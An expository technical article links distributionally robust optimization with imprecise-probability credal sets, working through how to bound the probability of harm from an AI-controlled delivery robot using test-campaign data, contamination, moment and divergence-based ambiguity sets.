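# Ambiguity sets from distributionally robust optimization as credal sets for bounding harm

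## Background: worst-case harm over a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a branch of mathematical optimization for making decisions under uncertainty when the exact probabilities are unknown. The decision-maker chooses a set of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, and judges each decision by its largest expected loss over the set. Statisticians and philosophers who study imprecise probability represent incomplete knowledge with closed, convex sets of distributions, called credal sets. When the loss is 1 if a harmful event happens and 0 otherwise, the largest expected loss is the largest probability of harm over the set, called the upper probability of harm. An engineer certifying a machine for release can use it as an upper bound on the chance of harm, provided that the true distribution belongs to the set.

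### Loss, harm and a test campaign

A loss function ℓ(x, z) assigns a number to each combination of a decision x and an outcome z, with larger numbers for worse results. Its expectation under a distribution P is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities in P. Much of the optimization literature uses losses that represent costs and lost sales. Safety work can use a much cruder loss, an indicator that equals 1 if the harm event occurs and 0 otherwise. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this turns a problem about expected losses into one about probabilities, since the expectation of an indicator is the probability of its event. Because the indicator is discontinuous, results that need a continuous or convex loss do not automatically apply to it.

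Suppose an engineer runs an AI-controlled delivery robot through 1,000 independent test episodes. For each episode, she records the safety margin, which is the smallest distance between the robot and any person, on a scale from 0 to 10 metres. Harm means contact, or a margin of 0.

| Safety margin (m) | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (harm) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 190 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 600 | 0.60 |
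| 6 | 190 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.01 |

The mean margin is 5 metres. Twenty episodes lie 3 metres from the mean and add 9 each to the sum of squared deviations, and 380 lie 1 metre away and add 1 each. The sum is 560, and dividing it by 1,000 gives a variance of 0.56. The empirical distribution gives each of the N observations weight 1/N, here 1/1,000, so its probabilities are the shares in the table and its probability of harm is zero.

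An estimate of zero is a poor basis for a safety claim, even though it is the value that makes a campaign without contact most probable. A robot that hit someone in one episode in 1,000 on average would still have about a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-episode campaign without contact (0.999 to the power 1,000). A fleet of such robots would then produce around a thousand contacts in its first million episodes. An estimate that is too high delays a release, while one that is too low can lead to injuries. The engineer therefore wants an upper bound on the true probability of harm and accepts that it may be well above the true value. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI call for a quantitative guarantee before deployment, which also requires such a bound.

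In *On indeterminate probabilities* (2016, first published in 1974), Isaac Levi held that an agent who cannot rule out failure should favour the policy that reduces the probability of failure as far as feasible. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that somebody can state that probability, which the engineer cannot do after a thousand episodes without a failure.

### From one distribution to all of them

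DRO sits between two older ways of handling uncertainty, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set the three problems side by side. In stochastic programming, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955, the decision-maker trusts one distribution P and solves

$$\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(x,Z)].$$

In robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973, she drops probabilities altogether and looks at the worst outcome in a set $\mathcal{Z}$:

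$$\min_{x}\; \sup_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} \ell(x,z).$$

In DRO she keeps the expectation but takes the worst case over an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions:

$$\min_{x}\; \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(x,Z)].$$

Here "sup" stands for the largest value, or for the ceiling that the values approach if none of them reaches it.

If P understates some danger, the decisions exposed to that danger look less harmful than they are, so minimization favors them. Different communities call this the optimizer's curse or overfitting. Robust optimization avoids this problem but treats every outcome in $\mathcal{Z}$ alike, however improbable, and Kuhn and colleagues give this as the reason researchers turned to sets of distributions.

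A small example shows how the three differ. The delivery robot will work at one of two sites, and the engineer does not know which. On each trip, a person steps into the robot's path, a person passes close to it, or the path stays clear. These outcomes have probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 at site A, and 0.03, 0.02 and 0.95 at site B. The engineer can run the robot at full speed, run it at half speed or leave it parked. Losses are in arbitrary units.

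| Decision | Loss, person in path | Loss, person close | Loss, path clear | Expected loss, site A | Expected loss, site B | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Half speed | 6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| Parked | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first expected loss, for instance, is 0.01 × 10 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.55. An engineer who trusted the site B figures would choose full speed. An engineer who considered only the worst outcome would leave the robot parked, because the loss would then be at most 2. The DRO decision is half speed. The worst site is A for full speed and B for half speed, so no single pessimistic distribution, fixed in advance, would give both worst-case values.

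How cautious DRO is depends on the size of the set. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe the two extremes: DRO reduces to stochastic programming if the set contains only the true distribution, and to robust optimization if it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes. For the test campaign, a set that contains only the empirical distribution gives a worst-case harm probability of 0. The set of all distributions on the scale from 0 to 10 gives 1, because it includes a distribution that puts all its probability on a margin of 0. Neither result is useful to a certifier, and any result between them depends on which distributions she includes.

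### An inventory problem

Operations researchers commonly credit Herbert Scarf with the first problem of this form. In 1958 he studied the newsvendor, a seller who must order stock before learning the demand, who wastes what she does not sell and loses the profit on what she cannot supply. The textbook solution needs the whole distribution of demand. Scarf supposed that the seller knows only its mean μ and standard deviation σ, and looked for the order that maximizes the expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. If a unit costs c, sells for p and has no resale value, the answer is

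$$q = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right),$$

unless the profit margin is so thin that she does better to order nothing. With mean demand 100, standard deviation 20, cost 2 and price 10, she orders 100 + 10 × (2 − 0.5) = 115 units. A seller who was sure that demand followed a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would order about 117.

Critics have called the model too conservative because its worst-case demand takes only a few possible values, unlike demand in a real market. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, reply that the order quantity is what matters in practice, and the small gap between 115 and 117 supports this. The reply is of little help to a certifier, who has to report the worst-case value itself. Her upper bound remains valid even if the worst-case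 distribution is unrealistic, but it may be higher than necessary.

The subject grew slowly for decades. Dupačová worked on it from 1966, and in the early 2000s Bertsimas and Popescu derived inequalities for probabilities from partial information about a distribution, which is close to what a harm bound requires. Delage and Ye gave the subject its current name, "distributionally robust optimization", in 2010. Meanwhile, financial mathematicians had arrived at worst-case expectations by a different route. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heathproposed the axioms of coherence in 1999 to define a sensible measure of financial risk. Under a mild continuity condition, every measure that satisfies these axioms is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

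### A theory of belief

The other origin is in philosophy and the foundations of statistics. John Maynard Keynes doubted in 1921 that every probability has a numerical value, and the statistician I. J. Good later held that most subjective probabilities can be placed only within an interval, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* relates. Levi went further in work from 1974 onwards, arguing that a rational person's state of belief can be a convex set of probability functions. Even someone who knows her own mind may judge that her evidence makes any single number "unwarranted and arbitrary". The engineer is in much the same position, since a thousand clean episodes don't single out a contact rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 10,000.

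Levi called such a set of distributions a "credal set". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one of the distributions. The upper probability of harm is then the highest probability that any member assigns to harm.

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* popularized the field's name and developed its statistical theory. Walley interpreted lower expectations as prices, as does Troffaes (2018) in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*. The lower expectation of a gamble is the most a person is prepared to pay for it, and the upper expectation is the least she is prepared to sell it for. An insurer who knew only what the engineer knows would therefore charge at least the upper probability of harm for a policy that pays 1 on contact.

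The decision rule that the two traditions share comes from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) derived it from axioms about preferences between acts in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in 1989. They weakened the classical independence axiom to require only that a person's ranking of two acts stay the same when both are mixed with the same constant act, which gives the same outcome in every state of the world. A person who satisfies their axioms behaves as if she had a set of priors and ranked each act by its smallest expected utility over that set. If loss is the negative of utility, she is solving a DRO problem. In the imprecise-probability literature, this rule is called Γ-maximin.

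One of Troffaes's numerical examples shows why the rule has critics there. Someone knows only that a coin lands heads with probability between 0.28 and 0.7, and chooses among six bets. Γ-maximin selects a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens, even though for every probability in the range, one of the other bets has a higher expected payoff. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* sets the maxmin rule beside a stricter standard, on which one act beats another only if it does at least as well under every prior in the set. In the two-site example, half speed beats parked on that standard, but it does not beat full speed, because full speed does better at site B.

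This dispute matters less for certification than it may seem to. A certifier only needs to check whether one system's upper probability of harm stays below a preset harm level α, so she does not have to rank every option by its worst case.

### The same number in both fields

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, state the connection between the fields in one line. If the ambiguity set is a credal set $\mathcal{M}$, then for a fixed decision x

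$$\overline{\mathbb{E}}_{\mathcal{M}}[\ell(x,Z)] \;=\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x,Z)].$$

The left side is the upper expectation of imprecise probability, and the right side is the worst-case risk of DRO. They are equal because both fields define their quantity as the same supremum. In practice, this means each field can use the other's methods. Operations researchers have efficient ways to compute the supremum, and imprecise probability has a worked-out account of what it means.

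The two delivery sites illustrate the identity. For the robot at full speed, the DRO calculation takes the larger of 0.55 and 0.40, which is 0.55. The imprecise-probability calculation uses the credal set, which also contains every mixture of the two distributions. A mixture with weight w on site A has expected loss 0.55w + 0.40(1 − w), which never exceeds 0.55, so the upper expectation is also 0.55.

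We can replace the loss with the indicator of harm, where harm at full speed means that a person steps into the path. Its expectation is 0.01 at site A and 0.03 at site B, so the upper probability of harm is 0.03. Site B is therefore the worst case for harm, although site A was the worst case for the loss. Which distribution in a set is worst depends on the function whose expectation is taken.

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) defines the lower probability of an event as its minimum probability over the credal set and the upper probability as its maximum. The upper probability of an event is therefore 1 minus the lower probability of its complement. At full speed, the lower probability of a trip without harm is 0.97, which is the same certificate as an upper probability of harm of 0.03.

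The upper probability of harm is a supremum over the ambiguity set, so it is at least as large as the probability of harm under any distribution in the set. If the true distribution belongs to the set, the true probability of harm therefore cannot exceed the upper probability. The argument gives no bound when the true distribution lies outside the set.

A very simple set shows how much the bound depends on that condition. It contains every distribution obtained by taking the empirical distribution of the test campaign and moving a fraction ε of the probability anywhere on the scale. Peter Huber introduced this contamination model in robust statistics in 1964. Chen and colleagues give its worst-case risk as (1 − ε) times the expected loss under the set's central distribution, here the empirical one, plus ε times the largest possible loss. With ε = 0.01, the upper probability of harm is 0.99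 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The thousand clean episodes contribute the zero, so the whole bound comes from the engineer's choice of ε. In imprecise probability, ε can be read as the probability that the source of information is unreliable, but someone still has to justify its value.

### Three families of sets

Most of the DRO literature that bears on harm bounds uses three other kinds of set. A moment set contains all distributions whose mean, variance or other averages satisfy stated constraints, as in Scarf's problem. A KL set contains all distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the centre, taken in a stated direction, is at most a radius r. This divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. A Wasserstein set contains all distributions that can be reached from the centre by moving probability between outcomes at an average transport cost of at most ε, where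 the cost grows with the distance moved. This ε is a radius, unrelated to Huber's fraction.

The first ambiguity sets were moment sets. Very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so a moment set always includes some that ample data would rule out. Kuhn and colleagues give this as the motive for sets with a centre and a radius, which an analyst can shrink as data accumulate. If the centre converges to the true distribution while the radius falls to zero, the problem reduces to stochastic programming under that distribution. The centre is usually the empirical distribution, which in the test campaign gives contact zero probability. The bound therefore depends on whether each family of sets allows distributions with probability at a margin of 0, and how much of the radius this uses.

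## Deciding what the set must cover

A bound on harm holds only if the relevant distribution lies in the ambiguity set. The engineer therefore has to decide which distribution is relevant before she chooses among moment, KL and Wasserstein sets. That decision depends on how she thinks the test campaign could be misleading.

The robot's clean record in the test hall may have been luck, since a robot that hits someone in one episode in 1,000 could easily have the same record. This is sampling error, and more episodes reduce it. But if the robot will work in a hospital corridor, where people step out of doorways, distribution shift means that even a million episodes in the hall would measure the wrong rate.

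The engineer may also have a wrong model of how harm arises. She counts a contact when the recorded margin reaches 0, but perhaps the sensor measures the distance to a person's torso and misses an outstretched hand. Perhaps the robot can hurt somebody by dropping its load from a metre away. More episodes or tests in the hospital would not reveal these problems, because she would still measure harm by the same margin.

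### What it means to belong to the set

An engineer who worries only about sampling error assumes that one fixed distribution produced all the episodes. She computes the set from the data and treats it as a confidence region. If she repeated the whole campaign many times, recomputing the set each time, it would miss the true distribution in at most a fraction β of the repetitions. Nieto-Barba, Montes and Miranda (2024), in *Distortions of imprecise probabilities*, similarly interpret lower probabilities as lower bounds on a "true" but unknown probability.

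A set that covers distribution shift represents a range of possible deployments. Its members can describe different real sites, such as a hospital and a warehouse with different contact rates, rather than competing guesses about one distribution. The upper probability of harm then bounds the rate of harm at every site in the range. This bound has no error level β, because we cannot tell from tests in the hall how often a new site will fall outside the range.

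The engineer usually has only her judgement to decide how much to allow for a wrong model of harm. She might decide that at most 0.2% of episodes involve an injury that her margin does not record, and add 0.2 percentage points to her bound. Her set is then a state of belief in the sense of Levi or Walley. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008) says that Walley's approach starts from upper and lower expectations and does not assume that a true precise distribution exists. On that view it makes no sense to ask whether the set contains the truth. The bound is a price at which she would insure the robot, and another engineer with the same data could name a different price without either being mistaken. If she wants to tell a regulator that the true probability of harm is below some figure, she has to assume that a true distribution exists.

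A real certificate will often have to cover more than one of these errors, and the sets can be built in stages. Nieto-Barba and colleagues start from a credal set on finitely many outcomes and add every distribution within a total variation distance δ of some member. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They prove that the enlarged set is also closed and convex. If the engineer's sampling bound is 0.30% and she allows a shift of δ = 1%, her upper probability of contact becomes 1.30%, and the allowance for unrecorded injuries raises it to 1.50%. Only the first 0.30 percentage points come from the thousand episodes, so reporting "1.50% with 95% confidence" without stating the other two allowances would be misleading.

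Chen and colleagues keep the parts separate in their method. They use the data to find a region of outcomes that, with confidence 1 − δ, contains at least 1 − γ of the true distribution's probability. (Their δ is an error level, like β, and is unrelated to total variation.) They then represent deployment by applying Huber's contamination model within that region. The contamination fraction ε remains an assumption no matter how much data they have.

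### What the error level adds

The confidence reading lets the engineer turn a statement about her procedure into a statement about harm. She fixes a harm level α in advance and deploys the robot only if its upper probability of harm is at most α. Consider one episode after deployment, independent of the tests and from the same distribution. The robot can be deployed and then cause harm in two ways:

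- The set missed the true distribution. This has probability at most β.
- The set contained the true distribution. The true probability of harm is then no larger than the upper probability, which is at most α for any deployed robot.

Adding the two gives

$$\Pr(\text{deployed and harm}) \;\le\; \alpha + \beta.$$

For the test campaign, the bound at β = 5% is 0.30%, the contact rate at which a campaign would still have a 5% chance of being clean. With α set at 0.30%, the argument supports a bound no tighter than 5.3%, because the guarantee allows 5% of campaigns to mislead her and doesn't limit the harm in those campaigns.

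She can do much better by demanding more confidence, because lowering β raises the bound for a clean campaign only with the logarithm of 1/β.

| Error level β | Bound after a clean campaign | α + β, with α equal to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30% | 5.30% |
| 1% | 0.46% | 1.46% |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 0.79% |
| 0.01% | 0.92% | 0.93% |

The sum is smallest when β is close to 1/N, which is 0.1% here. The usual 95% confidence level is therefore a poor choice for a certifier who cares about the sum, even though it gives the lowest bound in the table.

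The sum α + β is also crude. If passing the campaign requires 1,000 episodes without contact, a robot with contact rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^1,000. The chance that it passes and then hits someone in the next episode is p(1 − p)^1,000, which is at most 0.037% for any p. The engineer can calculate this because the passing rule is so simple. The α + β argument needs only the confidence guarantee, so it also works for ambiguity sets without such a formula.

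Both figures describe the robot before its tests, and neither is the probability that a robot already in service will hurt someone. If a manufacturer submitted only robots with a contact rate of 0.4%, about 1.8% of them would pass a clean campaign, and every one that passed would exceed the certified 0.30%. The guarantee would still be true, because the other 98% would never reach the public. But the guarantee doesn't protect a buyer who looks only at certified robots unless she knows something about what manufacturers submit.

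The two terms also behave differently across a fleet. If the true rate is 0.30%, a million episodes should produce close to 3,000 contacts. A misleading campaign is a single event that affects every copy of the robot in every episode, so a larger fleet does not average out its effect.

### When an ambiguity set is a credal set

A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of them. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) reserves the term "credal set" for sets with both properties, although any non-empty set of distributions has upper and lower expectations. *Robust Model Checking with Imprecise Markov Reward Models* (2021) applies the term to collections that need not be convex. Škulj (2018), in *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains*,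 states that for finitely many outcomes, credal sets in the stricter sense correspond one to one with upper expectations. This gives the stricter usage a practical advantage, because anyone who knows the worst-case expectation of every loss can reconstruct the set.

Some natural-looking ambiguity sets are not convex. Suppose the engineer caps the variance of the margin at 0.56 and leaves the mean free. The set then contains a distribution that always gives a margin of 0 and one that always gives 10, since both have variance 0. Their equal mixture has variance 25, so it is outside the set. The cap is also useless for bounding harm, because the set includes a distribution under which the robot hits someone every time. If she also fixes the mean at 5, the variance becomes the expectation of (z − 5)², which is linear in the distribution, so the set is convex.

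KL sets are convex whichever direction the divergence is taken in. Kuhn and colleagues write the divergence from a fixed centre as a supremum of affine functions of the distribution. The divergence of a mixture of two distributions is therefore at most the same weighted average of their divergences, so if both are at most r, the mixture's is too. Wasserstein sets are convex because transport plans can be mixed. If moving the centre's probability to P or to Q costs at most ε on average, then using the first plan for half of the probability and the second for the other half produces the equal mixture of P and Q at an average cost of at most ε.

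Closedness takes more care because it depends on how convergence is defined. Kuhn and colleagues use weak convergence, in which the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges. Under this definition, the set of distributions on the real line with mean 0 and variance 1 is not closed. For example, the distribution that puts probability 1/(2i²) on each of −i and i, and the rest on 0, has mean 0 and variance 1 for every positive integer i. As i grows, the outer points move away fast enough to keep the variance at 1, but their probability shrinks to 0, so the distributions converge to one that is certain to give 0 and has variance 0.

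This cannot happen on the scale from 0 to 10 metres. Kuhn and colleagues show that a moment set is compact (closed, with no probability able to escape to infinity) if the range of outcomes is closed and bounded, the functions whose averages it constrains are continuous, and the permitted averages form a closed set. A Wasserstein set of the kind used here is compact, even on an unbounded range, if the average distance of outcomes from zero is finite under the centre, which is always true of an empirical distribution. A KL set is compact on any closed range if the divergence runs from the member to the centre. If it runs from the centre to the member, the set is not compact on an unbounded range, because members can place a fixed amount of probability arbitrarily far away.

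Compactness guarantees that some distribution in the set attains the worst case if the loss is bounded above and never jumps down at a limit point. The indicator of contact meets this condition because a margin of exactly 0 counts as harm. An indicator for margins strictly below half a metre would not, so the engineer might be able to exhibit distributions that approach the worst case but none that attains it. The numerical bound would still be valid.

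### Filling in the gaps

An engineer whose set is not convex can form its convex hull by adding all the mixtures. This does not change the bound on expected loss, as the example of the two delivery sites showed. *Robust Model Checking with Imprecise Markov Reward Models* uses the same fact to leave out mixtures, computing an upper expectation from only the extreme points of the hull, which are the members that are not mixtures of others.

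Adding the limits is also harmless if there are finitely many outcomes or if the loss is bounded and continuous. If the loss is the indicator of harm on a continuous scale, adding them can raise the upper probability of harm from 0 to 1. For example, the set of all distributions under which contact has probability 0 is convex, and its upper probability of harm is 0. It contains the distributions that are certain to give margins of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 metres and so on. These converge weakly to certain contact, so the closed set has an upper probability of harm of 1. A stricter notion of convergence, which requires the expectation of every bounded function to converge, including indicators, avoids the jump. But the jump is also a fair warning, because no measurement could tell contact from a margin of a thousandth of a millimetre.

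Mixtures do matter when the certificate concerns something other than an expectation. One example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a stated fraction of the worst cases, here the worst 10%. With two possible deployments, the first might have a loss of 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. Half of its worst 10% of cases then have loss 10 and half have loss 0, so its CVaR is 5. If the loss in the second is always 6, its CVaR is 6. The worst-case CVaR over the two deployments is therefore 6.

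In an equal mixture, the loss is 10 with probability 0.025 and 6 with probability 0.5. The worst tenth of cases then consists of 0.025 at loss 10 and 0.075 at loss 6, which gives

$$\frac{0.025\times 10 + 0.075\times 6}{0.10} = 7.$$

With a weight of 18/19 on the first deployment, the mixture's CVaR reaches 7.9, which is higher than the CVaR of either deployment alone. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) proves that, for a class of risk measures that includes CVaR, the risk under a mixture is at least the average of the risks under its parts, taken with the same weights.

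Whether 6 or 7.9 is the right figure depends on what the set represents. A company that will send all its robots to one of two sites, but doesn't yet know which, faces a CVaR of at most 6. A company that may divide its fleet between the sites in any proportion can face a CVaR of 7.9 across the whole fleet. An engineer who adopts Levi's convex states of belief has already included the mixtures in the set. The question doesn't arise for the probability of harm, because taking the convex hull leaves its bounds unchanged.

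### Risk measures and upper expectations

CVaR over a single distribution is itself a worst case over a set, as the theory of coherent risk measures implies. Škulj lists the properties that make a functional the upper expectation of a credal set on finitely many outcomes. For losses X and Y and a constant c, the main ones are

$$\overline{\mathbb{E}}(X+Y)\le \overline{\mathbb{E}}(X)+\overline{\mathbb{E}}(Y), \qquad \overline{\mathbb{E}}(\lambda X)=\lambda\,\overline{\mathbb{E}}(X)\ \text{ for } \lambda\ge 0, \qquad \overline{\mathbb{E}}(X+c)=\overline{\mathbb{E}}(X)+c,$$

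together with monotonicity, which requires that a loss which is never smaller than another also has an upper expectation at least as large. He adds that the upper expectation lies between the smallest and largest values of the loss, which follows from the rest. These are also the axioms of coherence that Artzner and his co-authors proposed for financial risk. The sign conventions differ, since financiers usually start from gains. *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (2012) accordingly describes risk measures as scaled negations of lower expectations, and *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) counts coherent risk measures as a special case of Walley's theory.

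The first property is useful to a certifier with several hazards. At the two delivery sites, the upper probability that a person steps into the path is 0.03 (site B), and the upper probability that one passes close by is 0.09 (site A). Their sum, 0.12, bounds the probability that either happens. The exact upper probability is lower, 0.10, because the two worst cases occur at different sites. Separate teams can therefore certify separate hazards and add their bounds, though the total can be somewhat loose.

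Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fröhlich and Williamson for the link between DRO and upper expectations. That paper is about how risk measures relate to upper probabilities, and the upper probabilities of events do not always determine the worst-case expectation of a graded loss. The credal set of the two sites gives a person in the path a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, a person close by one between 0.02 and 0.09, and a clear path one between 0.90 and 0.95. Suppose the engineer keeps only these intervals. They also admit the distribution (0.03, 0.07, 0.90), which is not a mixture of the two sites' distributions. Its expected loss at full speed is 0.03 × 10 + 0.07 × 5 = 0.65, which exceeds the original set's worst case of 0.55 even though the upper probability of every event is unchanged.

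Nieto-Barba and colleagues found the same gap when they enlarged credal sets by total variation. The allowance δ can be applied to the lower probabilities of events or to each member of the set. Both methods give the same bounds for every event, but the first generally yields a larger set and looser bounds on expectations. Either method works if harm is a yes-or-no event, but an engineer who grades injuries by severity should keep the original set.

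### Reweighting the data or doubting the model

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) argue that ambiguity sets and credal sets serve different purposes even though both lead to a worst case. They describe DRO's ambiguity sets as reweightings of the observed data and credal sets as ranges of plausible models, and call the two "orthogonal".

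CVaR is an example of this reweighting. With a tail fraction τ, it is the largest expected loss over all distributions that multiply each original probability by at most 1/τ. For the test campaign and a tail of 10%, the worst such distribution multiplies the weight of the ten episodes at 2 metres by ten, to 0.10, and gives the remaining 0.90 to episodes at 4 metres. The average margin falls from 5 to 3.8 metres. The probability of contact stays at 0 because reweighting cannot raise a probability that was originally 0.

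Their driving experiment has the same structure. An agent uses a fixed dataset to plan a route to a target. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and leads to a crash in about 27% of drives, yet its average reward is better than that of a longer, safe detour. The dataset contains only a few observations of each hazardous cell. An agent that minimized CVaR under the estimated probabilities took the short route as long as the data contained no crash, because it estimated the crash probability at 0 and so found no bad tail to avoid. An agent that applied the same criterion to a credal set of crash probabilities never crashed, however few observations it had. The comparison isolates the effect of the credal set well, but the simulated world is small and its shortcut really is dangerous, so the agent lost little by being cautious. The same agent would presumably also avoid a harmless shortcut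 that it had seldom observed.

"Orthogonal" is too strong as a general description of DRO, however. A Wasserstein set can include distributions that assign probability to outcomes nobody has observed, and a moment set need not refer to individual observations. Löhr and colleagues class Chen and colleagues' method as a reweighting, although its contamination can fall anywhere in the chosen region. Löhr and colleagues' own credal sets start from a KL ball around a local estimate of the class probabilities, with a radius that shrinks as nearby training data accumulate. Operations researchers would recognize that ball as an ambiguity set.

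An analyst uses τ to decide how much the worst cases should count once the distribution is known, and the radius to decide how far she doubts the distribution. To certify a bound on harm, she needs to account for that doubt. If her set only reweights the thousand clean episodes, her upper probability of contact will be 0 however small she makes τ.

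## Bounding harm from means and variances

A moment set constrains only averages, so it can include distributions under which the robot hits someone even though no test episode ended in contact. The engineer keeps the mean margin of 5 metres and the variance of 0.56 from the test campaign. Her set contains every distribution from 0 to 10 metres with this mean and variance. Suppose for now that both numbers are exact, even though she estimated them from a thousand episodes.

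### A linear problem over distributions

The upper probability of harm over this set is the solution of

$$\max_{P}\; P(Z=0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[1]=1,\;\; \mathbb{E}_P[Z]=5,\;\; \mathbb{E}_P[(Z-5)^2]=0.56.$$

The objective and the constraints are all expectations, so they are linear in P. If the engineer recorded margins to the nearest centimetre, P would be a list of 1,001 non-negative probabilities subject to three equations, and finding the worst case would be an ordinary linear program. Such a program has an optimal solution with no more non-zero entries than equations, so some worst-case distribution puts probability on at most three margins.

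In *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2010) use a seesaw to explain the case where only the mean is fixed. Someone has a pound of play-dough and wants to put as much of it as possible beyond a given point while keeping the seesaw balanced. For the robot, the balance point is 5 and the goal is to put as much dough as possible at 0. Dough at 10 has the most leverage on the other side, so at most half the dough can go at 0, and the upper probability of harm is 50%. This is the bound from Markov's inequality. The half-and-half distribution has a variance of 25, so the variance constraint excludes it.

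### A quadratic that proves the bound

The engineer also has to prove that no distribution in the set is worse than the ones she has found. Suppose she has a quadratic q(z) = a + bz + cz² that is at least 1 at a margin of 0 and nowhere negative. It is then never smaller than the indicator of harm, so every distribution in the set satisfies

$$P(Z=0)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[q(Z)] \;=\; a+b\mu+c(\mu^2+\sigma^2).$$

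The right side depends only on the mean μ and the variance σ², so it is the same for every distribution in the set. The dual problem is to find the quadratic with the smallest expectation.

The quadratic (1 − z/t)² qualifies for any positive t, since it equals 1 at contact and is a square. Its expectation is

$$\frac{\sigma^2+(t-\mu)^2}{t^2}.$$

With t = 6 this gives 4.33%, and with t = 5 it gives 0.56/25 = 2.24%, which is the ordinary Chebyshev bound. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = μ + σ²/μ, or 5.112, and the bound becomes

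$$P(Z=0)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\mu^2}=\frac{0.56}{25.56}=2.19\%.$$

This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which Cantelli published in 1928. The quadratic also gives the worst-case distribution. A distribution reaches the bound only if the quadratic equals the indicator at every margin that has positive probability, which happens only at 0, where both are 1, and at 5.112, where both are 0. The mean then fixes the probabilities at 0.0219 for contact and 0.9781 for a margin of 5.112 metres. These give the required variance, 0.0219 × 25 + 0.9781 × 0.112² = 0.56. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, prove that no other distribution with this mean and variance attains the bound.

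An auditor can check such a certificate without repeating the search, by confirming that the quadratic satisfies its two conditions and computing one expectation. A poorly chosen quadratic still gives a valid bound, as t = 6 did. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for moment sets in general, the best function of this kind gives exactly the worst case, provided the permitted averages form a closed, bounded, convex set and do not lie at the edge of what any distribution could produce.

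### What the shape of the distribution adds

In the worst case, the robot either hits someone or passes at exactly 5.112 metres. Real margins vary more smoothly, and an engineer who can justify an assumption about the shape of their distribution gets a tighter bound. A common assumption is that the density rises to a single peak and then falls. For such distributions, Ion and colleagues multiply Cantelli's bound by 4/9, provided that the mean is at least √(5/3), or about 1.29, standard deviations from the harm threshold. The robot's mean is 6.7 standard deviations away, so the bound falls to 0.97%.

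The single-peak assumption doesn't fit the engineer's scale, however. In a single-peaked distribution, no single value except the peak can have positive probability. She records every contact as a margin of exactly 0, far from the peak near 5, so assuming a single peak would rule out contact and force her upper probability of harm to be 0. To use the 4/9 bound, she needs a scale that continues below 0. For each contact, she could record as a negative margin how much further away the person would have had to stand to avoid being hit. The worst case then puts 97.1% of episodes at 5.112 metres and spreads the other 2.9% evenly from there down to −2.556 metres. A third of that 2.9% lies below 0, which gives the 0.97%.

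The test campaign is evidence against a single peak. If the engineer rounded margins to the nearest metre, a single peak near 5 metres would make a margin of 3 metres at least as likely as a margin of 2. She saw ten episodes at 2 metres and none at 3. Given ten episodes at either 2 or 3 metres, the chance under a single peak that all ten are at 2 is at most 1 in 1,024. The same gap appears on the other side, at 7 metres.

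Even a smooth histogram would leave the region near contact uncertain. If contacts formed a second cluster with a rate of 0.3%, 5% of campaigns would record none of them. The engineer would also need to know why the margins vary. Ion and colleagues call the assumption natural in statistical process control, where engineers monitor measurements of manufactured parts. That is plausible if many small disturbances act on one process. A robot that normally keeps its distance but occasionally fails to detect a person has two processes, and the failures could form a second peak.

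Other assumptions give other bounds:

| Information assumed | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Margin between 0 and 10 | 100% |
| The same, with mean 5 | 50% |
| The same, with mean 5 and variance 0.56 | 2.19% |
| The same, and symmetric about the mean | 1.12% |
| Mean, variance and a single peak, with margins allowed below 0 | 0.97% |
| Normal distribution with this mean and variance | about 0.000000001% |

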